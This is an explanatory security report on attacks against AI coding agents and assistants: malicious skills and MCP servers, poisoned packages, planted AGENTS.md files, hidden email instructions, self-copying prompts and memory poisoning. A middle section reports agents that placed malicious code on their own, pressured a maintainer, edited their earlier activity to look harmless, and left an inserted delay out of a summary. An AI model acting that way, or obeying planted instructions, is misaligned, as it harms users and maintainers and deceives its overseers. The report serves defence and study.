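The fake Postmark server of September 2025 was harmless in its first versions, then began copying its users' email to an attacker. According to Noma, such a change can spread quickly because many users configure their agent to run the latest version of an MCP server, and the agent then fetches any new version each time it loads the server. Users of postmark-mcp with this setting would have received the malicious version automatically. Fixing the version number at a harmless release would have prevented this.

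Pinning a server to one version helps less when the server is malicious from the start, which may be more common. Infosecurity Magazine summarises a study by OX Security, a vendor, as finding that 82% of MCP servers were already malicious in the first version it saw, though this must be a share of the malicious servers, not of all servers. OX also reports that 67% ran on the publisher's own machines. Users of such a server can't read its code or keep an old version, and the publisher can change it between calls.

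The model also reads a description of each tool to decide when to use it, and an attacker can put instructions there. Island's *Your AI Can Be Given Secret Instructions in Plain English* (2026) examined 33,563 published builds of MCP servers and found a description containing an instruction not to mention a log. Island, which sells a browser for companies, notes that such an instruction works only if the application offers the tool, the agent calls it and the model follows the instruction. It found at least one potential problem in nearly half of the builds, though these problems weren't necessarily attacks.

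A harmless-looking server can also endanger data it can't access directly. *Toward Understanding Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) cites research in which an untrusted server extracted data from applications that were also connected to trusted servers. If the team connects its agent to a mail server and a weather server, it should vet the weather server as carefully as a server that can read the mail.

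### Why the counts differ

The share of skills that researchers call malicious ranges from 17% to about 0.3%. The highest figure is from the antivirus company Bitdefender, and Unit 42 cites it for OpenClaw's first few weeks. The lowest is from ESET, another antivirus company, whose report Help Net Security summarises in *Thousands of malicious AI skills found capable of stealing data, running malware* (2026). *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026), a technical report on two marketplaces, falls between the two, as does Unit 42's *Trust No Skill*, which compared what each skill on ClawHub claimed to do with what it did.

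| Who counted | What they examined | What they found | What the finding means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, early February | 2,857 skills on ClawHub | 341 (12%) | Malicious; a researcher validated each one |
| Koi, 16 February | Over 10,700 skills on ClawHub | 824 (about 8%) | Malicious |
| *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* | 3,984 skills | 76 (1.9%) | Confirmed malicious payloads |
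| Unit 42, early 2026 | 49,943 skills on ClawHub | 2,490 (5%) | Candidates for review, chosen by software |
| ESET, to May | Nearly 900,000 skills | Over 3,000 (about 0.3%) | Malicious |

Much of the difference comes from when and where the researchers looked. Koi first audited ClawHub when it was small and one campaign had just flooded it with malicious skills. ESET's collection is over 300 times as large, so the same few hundred skills would hardly affect its rate of malicious skills.

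Headline figures for "malicious" skills can also count different things. Unit 42 found that 80% of skills did something their description didn't mention, or claimed an ability they never used. It traced 81% of the mismatches it classified to careless developers. Its figure of 2,490 covers skills that combine abilities in a suspicious way, such as reading a password and then sending data out, but nobody confirmed that they were attacks. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* reports that 13.4% of skills have a critical security problem, about seven times the share with a confirmed malicious payload.

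The share of scanned skills that ESET found to be malicious fell from about 1% in March to 0.3% in May. The number of malicious skills rose from about 600 to over 3,000 because ESET scanned many more skills, with the total growing from 60,000 to almost 900,000. These figures can't show whether the average skill became more dangerous.

Some large numbers count all the skills analysed, not just the malicious ones. For example, VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) is based on 35,878 skills submitted to the service. These aren't a random sample, since people often submit a file because they already suspect it.

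OX Security's 542,207 components include skills and MCP servers, as well as ordinary packages from npm and PyPI, the main registries for JavaScript and Python. Among the flagged MCP servers, 22% contained instruction attacks and 16% contained code that runs on installation or import. Among the flagged skills, the figures were 26% and 0%. A skill is mostly text and often has nothing to run when someone installs it, which helps explain the 0%, although the fake ponytail did start a program during installation. The figure also excludes scripts that the agent runs later. A scanner that looks only for malicious code would miss much of what OX found.

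### What a scanner's alarm is worth

Suppose a marketplace has 900,000 skills, of which 3,000 are malicious, roughly as in ESET's data. An invented scanner catches 95% of the malicious skills and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones. It correctly flags 2,850 malicious skills and misses 150. It also flags 2% of the 897,000 harmless skills, or 17,940. The chance that a flagged skill is really malicious is

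$$\frac{2{,}850}{2{,}850 + 17{,}940} \approx 14\%$$

About six in seven alarms are false, even though the scanner correctly classifies at least 95% of malicious and harmless skills alike. Harmless skills are so much more common that even a small error rate among them produces more alarms than the malicious skills do. At ten minutes per alarm, reviewing all 20,790 would take almost 3,500 hours.

The same scanner would have done much better on ClawHub in early February, when 341 of 2,857 skills were malicious. It would have raised about 324 true alarms and 50 false ones, so 87% of its alarms would have been correct. A buyer therefore needs to know how common malicious skills are, as well as the vendor's accuracy figures, to estimate what share of alarms will be false.

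Alfred and Bob (2026), in *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours*, ran NVIDIA's scanner over 107 skills, plug-ins and sets of configuration files at one company. It raised 276 serious warnings. They read all of them and found nothing malicious. Seven warnings were accurate but described known or harmless practices, and 269 were false. Some pointed to text that quoted an attack to warn the agent about it. The scanner also blocked nine of ten malicious skills they wrote as a test. Ten skills are too few to give a reliable detection rate, and the people who wrote them also judged the result.

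A false alarm often does little harm to someone installing a skill, because another skill may do the same job, so the team can reject anything a scanner flags. A clean result is harder to rely on. In the invented example, only about one in 5,900 unflagged skills is malicious, but this assumes that the scanner misses malicious skills at random. Real attackers can test a skill against public scanners and change it until it passes. Researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology disguised 1,613 real malicious skills, and one of their methods got past every scanner more than 90% of the time, according to Help Net Security's *Malicious AI agent skills can slip past the scanners* (2026).

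Adding more scanners doesn't clearly solve the problem. The Next Web cites research in which seven major scanners agreed on fewer than one in 500 of their combined flags. Requiring agreement would discard nearly every flag, while rejecting every skill that any scanner flagged would block many legitimate ones.

The Hong Kong researchers had more success by running each skill in a sandbox and watching what it did. A skill has to read a password before it can send it out, however the attacker disguises the skill. Their tool caught 97% of attacks in an artificial test, with about 2% false alarms, and 87% of real malicious skills. Its false-alarm rate matches the hypothetical scanner's, so it would produce about as many false alarms on a large marketplace. A trial run also wouldn't have caught AIR's skill, because the page behind the link was still genuine when people checked it.

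### A vetting procedure

The team should follow these steps for every skill, plug-in and MCP server, including the ten skills it already has. If possible, someone other than the person who wants the add-on should do the reading.

1. Identify the publisher. As with a model file, the team should follow a link from the original author's own site or repository, because a search is likely to turn up copies as well. For a tool that connects to a company's service, the publisher should normally be that company, which postmark-mcp's wasn't. Stars and a place in a well-known collection aren't evidence of who wrote the add-on. If the team can't find out who controls it, it should choose another. OX could find an owner for the source code of only 70% of MCP servers, compared with 93% of npm packages, so this rule will exclude some honest servers.

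2. Read the instructions and everything that comes with them. This means the complete text of the skill, its scripts and the description of every tool on an MCP server. The reader should open the raw text, because a formatted view can hide comments that the model still receives. The main question is whether the stated purpose requires each action. A weather tool doesn't need the agent's keys. The team should reject an add-on that includes a program it doesn't need, asks someone to paste a command from an unknown page, or tells the agent to keep something from the user.

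3. Refuse remote instructions. The team shouldn't install a skill that directs the agent to fetch a page and follow it. If the skill is otherwise useful, a programmer can read the page, save a copy with the skill and replace the link. The same applies to lists of recommendations, as in money-radar. Some skills need live data, such as exchange rates, and the team may decide to accept them, but the data can still carry hidden instructions.

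4. Pin the version. The team should keep its own copy of each skill at the version somebody read, and turn off automatic updates. For an MCP server that runs on the team's computers, it should specify an exact version instead of the latest one, and do the same for the packages the server depends on. The team can't do this for a server that runs on the publisher's machines, so it should prefer one it can run itself.

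5. Recheck on every change. Before updating, someone should compare the new version with the old one and read every difference, including changes to tool descriptions. A new owner or publisher should prompt a complete review even if the files are the same. The team also needs to follow security news about the add-ons it uses, because a pinned version won't receive fixes for ordinary flaws until someone approves an update.

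A scanner can run before step 2, so that nobody spends time on an add-on the team will reject anyway. Trend Micro also recommends testing new skills on a separate machine. Such a test may reveal programs that start during installation or ordinary use, as in TrojanPony and the two fake betting tools.

### Where the procedure breaks

The procedure depends on a careful reader, and there may be little to notice, as with AIR's skill. The third step would have stopped that skill only if the team had applied the rule to a link that looked like ordinary documentation. A team that exempts documentation from well-known companies would have to verify every address, and may get one wrong.

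Checking the publisher fails when an attacker takes over an honest publisher's account. TrojanPony's 20 compromised repositories belonged to real developers, so checking their identities would have found nothing wrong. Pinning the version protects a team that installed the add-on before the takeover, but a team that installs it afterwards has to read through it to find the malicious change.

An agent may also bypass the procedure by finding an add-on itself. Island studied a campaign with some 800 fake skills and MCP servers and found that Claude Code, Gemini and ChatGPT all found the campaign's malicious repositories without being given a link. An agent could then mistake the attacker's setup guide for real documentation and pass the steps on to the user. The team should therefore block its agent from installing add-ons, and treat any add-on the agent recommends like one from a stranger.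 Instruction files in a downloaded project's folder can influence an agent much as a skill does, even if nobody installs a skill.

Removing a malicious skill may not undo what it did. Unit 42 found early ClawHub skills that set up a scheduled task, which kept contacting the attacker after the user deleted the skill. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026) describes others that changed how the agent would behave the next time it started.

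The most common limit on vetting is time. Six people can read ten short skills, but perhaps not a plug-in with hundreds of dependencies, and they are unlikely to read every update with the same care. The team can reduce the work by installing fewer add-ons. Hoppe recommends writing skills yourself, which is often realistic because many are only a page or two of instructions. A skill the team wrote has no unknown publisher and changes only when the team edits it. It can still send the agent to somebody else's web page, so the rule against remote instructions still applies.

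## Protecting coding assistants and the software they install

Most of what a coding agent installs comes from outside skill marketplaces. If one of the six programmers asks the agent to add PDF export to the invoicing software, the agent will probably pick a package from npm or PyPI and install it with its dependencies. Many packages can run code during installation, and that code may run with the programmer's permissions before the programmer reads the agent's summary.

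### Why a programmer's laptop is worth attacking

Programmers' laptops hold secrets (passwords, keys and tokens). SC Media reports that GitGuardian, which sells software for finding leaked credentials, found more than 10 secrets on about 30% of the compromised machines it analysed and more than 100 on 5%. A single secret can be enough for an attacker if it is a publishing token, which lets a programmer release new versions of a package.

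PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how attackers use these tokens. Most malware on PyPI arrives as a new package. In a more recent kind of attack, someone steals a publishing token, adds malware to a package that is already popular, and collects more tokens from the people who install it. Those tokens give access to further packages, and the attack repeats for as long as it yields new tokens. As with TrojanPony's hijacked repositories, checking the publisher doesn't help, because the malware is released through the real publisher's account.

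A coding agent installs bad releases sooner than a person would, has keys of its own, and can leave keys where strangers will find them. The security vendor Check Point examined about 46,500 published packages and found that 428 accidentally included a Claude Code settings file, according to ETN's *Tekoälyagentti voidaan kaapata projektitiedostolla* (2026). About one in 13 of those files held keys that still worked.

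### Amazon Q: an order to delete everything

Amazon Q Developer is an Amazon Web Services coding assistant that programmers install as an editor extension. Version 1.84.0, released on 17 July 2025, contained a prompt that an intruder had written. AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025) describes it as an instruction to delete the user's local files and then their cloud storage, servers and user accounts, under the pretext of cleaning the system.

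The intruder told the news site 404 Media that they submitted a change to the extension's public repository on 13 July and received "admin credentials on a silver platter", according to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with 'wiper' prompt* (2025). AWS confirms in *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) that an access token in the build system had more rights than it needed, and that the intruder used it to add the malicious code to the repository. The next release included that code automatically.

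AWS, assessing its own product, inspected the code and concluded that a syntax error had kept it from running, so it changed nothing in any customer's environment. SC Media's figure of more than 964,000 installs counts every install since the extension first appeared, so fewer people must have received version 1.84.0.

AWS replaced the token, removed the malicious code and released version 1.85.0. It also told customers to remove 1.84.0, because existing copies still contain the code, even though it can't run. If the attacker had made no mistake, these steps would not have helped a user on 17 July. The extension came from AWS through the official channel, and the destructive part was a request in English to an assistant that already had permission to delete things.

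Users can still limit what such a request could destroy by giving the assistant cloud keys that allow reading but not deletion, and by keeping backups it can't reach. Approval prompts are a weaker safeguard. In *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), published three months later, AWS acknowledged that other researchers had got the assistant to run some commands without asking for confirmation.

### Nx: malware that put the victim's AI tools to work

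Nx is a build tool for programmers with about six million installs a week. On 26 August 2025 attackers published infected versions of several Nx packages on npm. Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity*, the project's own account, describes how the attackers exploited a weakness in Nx's automated build to steal its publishing token, which they used to release packages directly. A script in each package ran after installation, searched the computer for sensitive data and uploaded what it found to public GitHub repositories.

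The script also tried to get AI tools on the victim's computer, such as Claude and Gemini, to help with the search. Docker's *Coding agent horror stories* explains that a coding agent is useful for this because it is already installed and signed in, and it may read anything the programmer can read, whereas an ordinary credential stealer has to bring its own search program and a fixed list of places to look. The malware started the agents in a mode that skips approval, so the prompts didn't protect even programmers who had left them on. A limit on what an agent can read has to be enforced outside the agent, where the program that starts the agent can't switch it off.

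Kurmi (2025), writing for the security firm StepSecurity, calls this the first documented malware to use AI command-line tools for searching and stealing. It's unclear how much the tools added. Deepwatch, another security vendor, notes that the tools refused some requests, and the script could also search without them.

In *The Nx s1ngularity attack*, GitGuardian counted 2,349 credentials stolen from 1,079 computers. Over 1,100 of the credentials still worked when it checked. Attackers later used stolen credentials to make 10,767 private repositories public, which exposed another 82,901 secrets. The infected packages had been available for only four hours according to Strumpflohner, or just over five according to Kurmi.

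Nx's staff could tell the packages were fakes because they lacked the signature that Nx's build system normally adds. But npm installed them anyway, since it doesn't require a signature. Nx has since replaced long-lived publishing tokens with trusted publishing, in which the registry accepts a release only from the project's own build system and issues a new credential for each release. A person must also approve each release with a second factor, such as a code from a phone.

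### LiteLLM: a poisoned AI library

LiteLLM is a Python library that lets a program send requests to models from many companies. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two infected versions on PyPI. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the malware was designed to collect cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets and send them to an address that looked like one of LiteLLM's own.

People could get the malware without choosing LiteLLM, because agent frameworks and MCP servers install it as a dependency. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* found 2,337 packages on PyPI that depend on the library, and 88% of them would have allowed the infected versions.

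The attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran in its build process. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) explains that the build always fetched the newest version of Trivy, and a compromised version ran during a scan. That version could read the keys for publishing LiteLLM because every step of the build shared one environment, where the keys were permanently stored. If LiteLLM had pinned Trivy to a specific version, the build might never have run the compromised one, and running Trivy in a separate environment would have kept it from reading the keys.

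The published counts disagree about how long this lasted:

| Who counted | Time available | Downloads |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | About 40 minutes | Not given |
| FutureSearch | 46 minutes | 47,000 |
| PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | Over 119,000 |

PyPI's figures are probably the best because it runs the registry and gives separate times for the upload, the first report and the quarantine. The difference matters because the shorter estimates would imply that anyone who installed LiteLLM an hour after the upload was unaffected. LiteLLM advises anyone who installed it between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC that day to check. The download counts do not measure the number of victims.

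PyPI also used its download count to estimate the share of LiteLLM installs with no fixed version, which get the newest one. LiteLLM normally has 15 to 20 million installs a week, or about 1,700 a minute. The infected versions had about 780 downloads a minute, so PyPI estimates that share at 40–50%. LiteLLM's official packaged server, which fixes the version of everything it depends on, was unaffected.

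The attack was discovered partly by luck. According to Trend Micro's *Your AI stack just handed over your root keys* (2026), a bug made the malware start endless copies of itself, which crashed machines. *My minute-by-minute response to the LiteLLM malware attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that Callum McMahon, who reported the malware to PyPI, had used Claude to examine the package and confirm that it was malicious. PyPI received its first report 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload and quarantined the package 1 hour 12 minutes later. Malware that caused less obvious problems would presumably have stayed available for longer.

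### AGENTS.md: orders in the Downloads folder

Programmers often put a text file called AGENTS.md in a project folder to tell coding agents how to work on the project. Claude Code uses CLAUDE.md in the same way. Forever Security, which sells software that monitors agents, found a malicious AGENTS.md in the Downloads folder of a customer's computer. It published the case on 22 October 2026, according to Mynavi News' *CodexとClaude Codeに攻撃の恐れ、悪意ある指示ファイルで不正コード実行* (2026). The file looked like long and rather dull engineering guidelines, but it had led the customer's agent to try to install function-color, a malicious npm package. Forever's software blocked the installation.

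There is good evidence for the file, but nobody knows how it got into the Downloads folder. A website can save a file there without the user clicking anything, and Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* reports that the news site BleepingComputer confirmed this with a harmless file. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* says that Forever's researchers assume a compromised website was responsible.

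Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) describes Forever's tests of the attack. OpenAI's Codex follows AGENTS.md files only in trusted folders, but Downloads counts as trusted once the user has worked there. The researchers opened Codex in that folder and gave it an unrelated task. In more than 90% of attempts, Codex changed its own settings and then ran the attacker's package, which most of the tests replaced with a harmless program. The settings apply to the whole computer, so every later session would also run the attacker's command, in any project.

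Claude Code was harder to fool, and the researchers had to write a different file for it. In about half of their attempts, it redirected its own traffic to a server they controlled. The traffic included the user's login token, which was enough to take over the account. These rates come only from Forever, and they don't measure how the two products would respond to the same file, because the two attacks had different aims.

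About half of Forever's customers have run an agent in their Downloads folder at least once, and Clubic reports more than 1,300 Claude Code sessions started there. Customers of a firm that monitors agents probably use agents more than most people do, but running them in Downloads is clearly not rare.

Forever argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent is supposed to follow the instructions in its folder. It advises people never to start an agent in the Downloads folder, to read any instruction file they didn't write, and to check the agent's settings for unfamiliar servers. It also advises anyone who finds a planted file to replace their login token.

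The same caution applies to any project that comes from a stranger. Google Cloud describes a real malicious settings file, in a folder named "coding-challenge", that would lead the user to download and run hidden code once they opened the project. No engine on VirusTotal flagged it for several days. Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* summarises tests in which hidden instructions in a project's README, the file that explains how to set it up, made agents leak data in up to 85% of cases. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) covers a demonstration by Mozilla's 0DIN team in which the repository contained no obvious malware, but the agent fetched malware while following what looked like routine setup steps.

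Many editors limit what can happen in a folder until the user says they trust it. Forever found that one click on a link in a malicious project could let a local file read the rest of the disk in Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop. Microsoft and Anthropic rejected its reports, saying the user had already agreed to trust the project, according to Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026). Anthropic accepted a report that Noma filed a day later. Gal Weizman of Forever objects that an agent is unusable in a folder it doesn't trust, "so everyone just hits 'Trust'". He is probably right about most users. Codex and VS Code still had no fix on 29 October, so the team should open unfamiliar projects only on a machine without keys.

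An instruction file can also come from a dependency. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes an exercise in which a malicious package detected that it was running under Codex and wrote its own AGENTS.md. Codex then added a five-minute delay to the program it was working on and left the change out of its summary. OpenAI replied that this adds little risk, because an attacker who controls a dependency can already run code. That is true of the programmer's computer, but Codex also wrote the delay into the source code, so it could reach customers who never installed the malicious package, and Codex's summary would give a reviewer no reason to look for it.

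### Package names that nobody has registered

Because a language model predicts likely text, it can produce a plausible name for a package that doesn't exist. Normally the installation fails and the agent tries something else. But if an attacker has already registered the name, the agent installs the attacker's package.

Documentation can contain such names too. Many websites now publish a file called llms.txt that describes the site for AI agents. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reports that researchers examined these files on 6,214 domains belonging to large companies and defence contractors. On 120 of the domains, about 2%, a file pointed to packages or web addresses that nobody had registered. A model may have invented some of the names, and others could have come from typing errors or from packages that were later renamed.

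The researchers registered some of the names and published packages that only reported their own installation. Within an hour, a machine at a Fortune 500 company had installed one, and a few dozen more installations followed. Claude, Codex and an agent called Hermes all installed them.

The 2% measures how often documentation is faulty, not how often a team's own model makes up a package name while writing code. That second rate can vary with the model, the programming language and the request, so a figure for an older model is a poor guide to a current one. Whatever the rate, the agent should be able to install only packages that someone has already approved. For a new name, a person should check that the project's own website links to it. Companies should also search their own documentation for names that a stranger could claim.

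### When an AI agent places the malicious code

In the cases described so far, a person either wanted the malware to run or was testing whether it could. In 2026, AI agents also placed malicious code that no human attacker had planned. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its model Mythos 5 had published a malicious package on PyPI during a misconfigured test and that the package ran on 15 systems, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

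In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that agents had pressed a real software maintainer to accept malicious code. The maintainer rejected it, according to Business Standard (August 2026). PC Gamer's *Welcome to the internet in 2026* (2026) quotes AISI's account that when someone publicly challenged the agent's proposed change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The agent also sent messages and files to real people to persuade them, or their coding tools, to run malicious code. AISI said it had not previously seen an agent aim such attempts at real people.

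AISI has also measured this behaviour in simulation. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out a supply chain attack in 29.2% of runs, although nobody had asked for one and the targets were outside its task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%. AISI had switched off the filters OpenAI uses to block hacking, so these rates don't predict how the released product will behave, but they are a reason not to assume that newer models will be safer in this respect.

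There may be other cases. Willison (2026) links to a report by Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx which alleges that OpenAI's agents attacked RubyGems, the main registry for the Ruby language, in May.

No criminal was involved, but somebody still had to remove Mythos 5's package from any system where it was installed. A scanner could in principle find it too, because the agent had left a malicious file behind.

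An agent changes the threat model because it may attack whichever package or maintainer happens to help it complete a task. A small firm can often rule out state attackers because they have no motive to target it, but it can't rule out an agent that way. The aftermath may also be easier to deal with, because a laboratory has records of what its agent did and can warn the victims, which criminals don't do. Disclosure can still take months, as the tests Anthropic disclosed in July dated back to April.

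A team that runs agents could also become the source of an attack, so the six programmers should not let an unattended agent publish packages, propose changes to other people's projects or write to strangers.

### What each control would have stopped

Several of the controls the affected companies recommend overlap, but none covers all four main cases. The table shows what each control would have done for a user if the malware had worked as its author intended.

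| Control | Amazon Q | Nx | LiteLLM | AGENTS.md |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed versions | Yes, with automatic updates off | Yes | Yes | No, the agent adds a new package |
| Three-day delay | Doubtful, AWS's notice came after six days | Yes | Yes | No, the package was about two years old |
| Short-lived keys | No, the aim was deletion | Limits later use of stolen keys | Limits later use of stolen keys | Limits use of a stolen login |
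| No agent in untrusted folders | No | No | No | Yes |

Fixing versions works best with a lock file, which records every package a program needs and a fingerprint of its contents. PyPI warns that a plain list of version numbers isn't enough, because an attacker with a publishing token could add an infected file to an old release without changing its version number. PyPI now refuses new files for releases more than 14 days old, as Willison notes, but fingerprints protect teams that use registries without such a rule. A lock file doesn't show whether a package the agent has just added is malicious, so someone should review every change to the lock file.

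With a delay, the installer ignores any release younger than, say, three days. The infected Nx and LiteLLM packages were gone within hours, and PyPI took 3 hours 42 minutes to quarantine telnyx, another Python package that attackers had infected using a stolen token. The usual Python installers can apply the delay across a whole computer. The delay also holds back releases that fix security flaws unless the team makes an exception, which some update tools do automatically.

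Willison calls the delay probably the best defence currently available, but acknowledges that it relies on somebody else noticing the attack first. If everyone had waited three days, no machine would have crashed on the first morning of the LiteLLM attack. The delay would still be useful if everyone adopted it, because researchers scan new packages on PyPI without waiting for victims, but it would probably catch less than it does now. An agent that can run commands may also be able to override the delay, since PyPI's instructions include a way for users to do so. To prevent this, a team can have its computers install only from its own package server and enforce the delay there.

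Short-lived keys would have helped most after the Nx theft, when over 1,100 stolen credentials still worked. They don't stop a thief who uses a key immediately, so the team also needs to limit what each key can do. For example, the agent that writes the invoicing software doesn't need the key that releases it to customers.

Independent review means someone other than the programmer who ran the agent reads the actual changes, including those to lock files, instruction files and settings. NVIDIA's exercise shows why reading the agent's summary is not enough. Another model can help, as Claude did for McMahon, but it should run outside the project folder so that it doesn't load the same instruction file as the agent.

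Review also has to be impossible to skip. Nx already required a second person to approve every change, but the attackers avoided this by publishing directly with the stolen token. Strumpflohner says the project's one critical mistake was letting anyone who got into its trusted repository publish to npm. For a team of six, the equivalent rule is that no release goes to customers from one person's laptop and a second programmer approves each release from a different computer.

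## Containing malicious instructions in what the assistant reads

In its threat model, the six-person team ranked the agent's inbox as the most serious path of attack. Careful control over packages and add-ons doesn't protect the agent from attacks that arrive this way.

### How an email can instruct an assistant

Suppose a customer emails to ask for a copy of an invoice. Below the signature, in white text on a white background, the customer has added a request that any AI summarising the message finish with a sentence about penguins. A programmer asks the agent to summarise the new mail. The agent fetches the email as plain text, which removes the colour, and adds it to the programmer's request. As with the recruiter's CV, the model may follow the hidden request as well, and end an otherwise correct summary with a sentence about penguins.

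In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions in something that another person's assistant will read later, instead of typing them into the assistant as in a direct injection. Brodt and colleagues point out that one poisoned page or document can affect everyone whose assistant retrieves it, with no extra work for the attacker.

An attacker could instead use the hidden line to ask the team's agent to forward customers' records, as in Van hamme and colleagues' OpenClaw example.

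### The seven stages of the promptware kill chain

A kill chain is the sequence of steps that an attack goes through to reach its goal. Defenders use the idea because they can stop an attack by breaking any step it depends on. Brodt and colleagues' seven stages of promptware look roughly like this in an assistant that reads email:

| Stage | What happens in the assistant | What can interrupt it |
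|---|---|---|
| Initial access | It reads an email with hidden instructions | Keeping outside text away from the model that chooses actions; filters catch some injections |
| Privilege escalation | The email talks the model into something it was trained to refuse, for example by giving it a role to play | Safety training, and permissions that the model can't change |
| Reconnaissance | The model works out which files, accounts and tools it can reach | Giving it less to find |
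| Persistence | The email stays in the mailbox and turns up in later searches, or the assistant saves the instructions to its memory | Asking the user before saving anything; clearing the memory |
| Command and control | The assistant keeps fetching new orders from a web page | Blocking unapproved web addresses |
| Lateral movement | It copies the instructions into a reply, or starts another application | Comparing outgoing text with incoming text; limiting tools to the current task |
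| Action on the objective | It sends out customer records or makes a payment | Limits on recipients and amounts; a sandbox; an approval step |

Reconnaissance comes third because the attacker doesn't have to study the system beforehand and can use the injected text to get the model to study it from the inside. Brodt and colleagues found no defence aimed specifically at this stage. Attackers can skip stages, and most do. Command and control is the most demanding stage because it needs a lasting foothold and an assistant that fetches text from the internet.

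Brodt and colleagues illustrate the chain with an attack on Google's assistant, in which researchers put instructions in the title of a calendar invitation. When the victim asked about upcoming meetings, the assistant read the title, started Zoom and streamed video of the victim. The invitation provided persistence, and starting Zoom counted as lateral movement. The attack involved no reconnaissance and no command and control.

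### What the review of 36 cases supports

Brodt and colleagues reviewed 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. Their table lists 22 that went through four or more stages, and counting the individual cases gives the same total. Of these, 13 had four stages and nine had five, the most in any case. They give the figure as at least 21 in the abstract and at least 15 in the introduction, but the 15 covers only cases from 2025 and 2026.

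The total of 22 cases depends on a generous definition of persistence. An email that stays in a mailbox until the assistant retrieves it counts as persistent, so almost any attack through stored messages or documents gains a stage. If this kind of storage didn't count, five cases would drop to three stages and the total would fall to 17.

Some stages are also much rarer than others. By the paper's classification, 17 of the 36 cases persisted and 11 moved laterally, but only two received outside commands through prompts and only one included reconnaissance. Lateral movement doesn't always mean reaching new victims, as the Zoom case shows.

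Nearly all the cases are researchers' tests. One exception is Freysa, though it was a public game in which players competed to talk an AI agent out of the money in a cryptocurrency wallet. In November 2024, a player who posed as an administrator won about $47,000. Nassi also co-wrote three of the 36 studies, and all three are among the nine that reached five stages. The classification may still be right, but an independent researcher should repeat it.

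### Morris II: a prompt that copied itself

One of Nassi's three studies is Morris II, named after the Morris worm that spread across the early internet in 1988. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi presented it in March 2024 in *Here Comes the AI Worm*. They built their own email assistants on models including Gemini Pro and GPT-4. The assistants stored old messages and searched them for relevant ones when drafting a new email.

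The attack began with an email that used role-play to make the model follow its instructions. When the user later asked for a draft, the assistant retrieved this email, copied its instructions into the draft and added personal data from other messages. Once the user sent the draft, the recipient's assistant stored it and could repeat the process.

The experiment took place in a laboratory with assistants the researchers had designed, so it couldn't show how a commercial product with its own protections would respond. The models are also long out of date. The experiment did establish that text alone can contain both the harmful instruction and the instruction to copy it, and that the user can spread both by sending an ordinary email.

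### EchoLeak: data theft without a click

EchoLeak affected a real product, Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers questions using a company's email and documents. The security firm Aim Security disclosed it in June 2025. An attacker sent an employee an ordinary-looking email containing instructions for Copilot. If the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot might retrieve the email together with confidential files. The instructions made Copilot put some of the files' text into a web address in its answer. The application fetched that address automatically, as it would a picture, and sent the text to the attacker in the process.

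People call this a zero-click attack because the victim only has to use Copilot normally, without opening the email or following a link. The flaw's official severity score was 9.3 out of 10. Researchers demonstrated EchoLeak against a live product, but no theft using it is known. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had not affected any customers.

The fix closed one path through Copilot. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot*, reports three similar methods, together named ReLeak. There is no evidence that criminals used them, despite the headline, and Microsoft has patched them too.

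Salesforce's Agentforce, which runs agents on companies' customer records, has a similar history. In 2025 researchers made it leak data through a web form for sales enquiries, in an attack called ForcedLeak. Salesforce allowed the agent to contact only approved domains, but one of these had expired and anyone could buy it for $5. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the security firm Zenity disclosed three more flaws, which could also be exploited through a poisoned sales form. Salesforce had fixed them by 19 August. A list of approved domains is still useful, but someone needs to check that the company still owns every domain on it.

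### Instructions saved in memory

Many assistants now save facts about their users and reuse them in later conversations. Brodt and colleagues consider a poisoned memory a stronger form of persistence than a poisoned email. The email can affect the assistant only when it is retrieved, whereas the memory is included in every later conversation.

In September 2024 the researcher Johann Rehberger showed that a web page could plant instructions in ChatGPT's memory that made the assistant leak data in later sessions. A month later he planted an instruction to keep checking a GitHub page for new commands. This was the first of the review's two cases of command and control through prompts.

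The second, Reprompt, needed no stored memory. The victim clicked a link that opened Microsoft's consumer Copilot with the attacker's request already filled in, and Copilot then fetched further requests from the attacker's server. *Researchers Reveal Reprompt Attack Allowing Single-Click Data Exfiltration From Microsoft Copilot* (The Hacker News, 2026) quotes the security firm Varonis as saying that the attacker kept control even after the victim closed the chat. The link contained only the first request, so a defender who inspected only the link couldn't tell what data the attacker had taken. Microsoft fixed this flaw as well.

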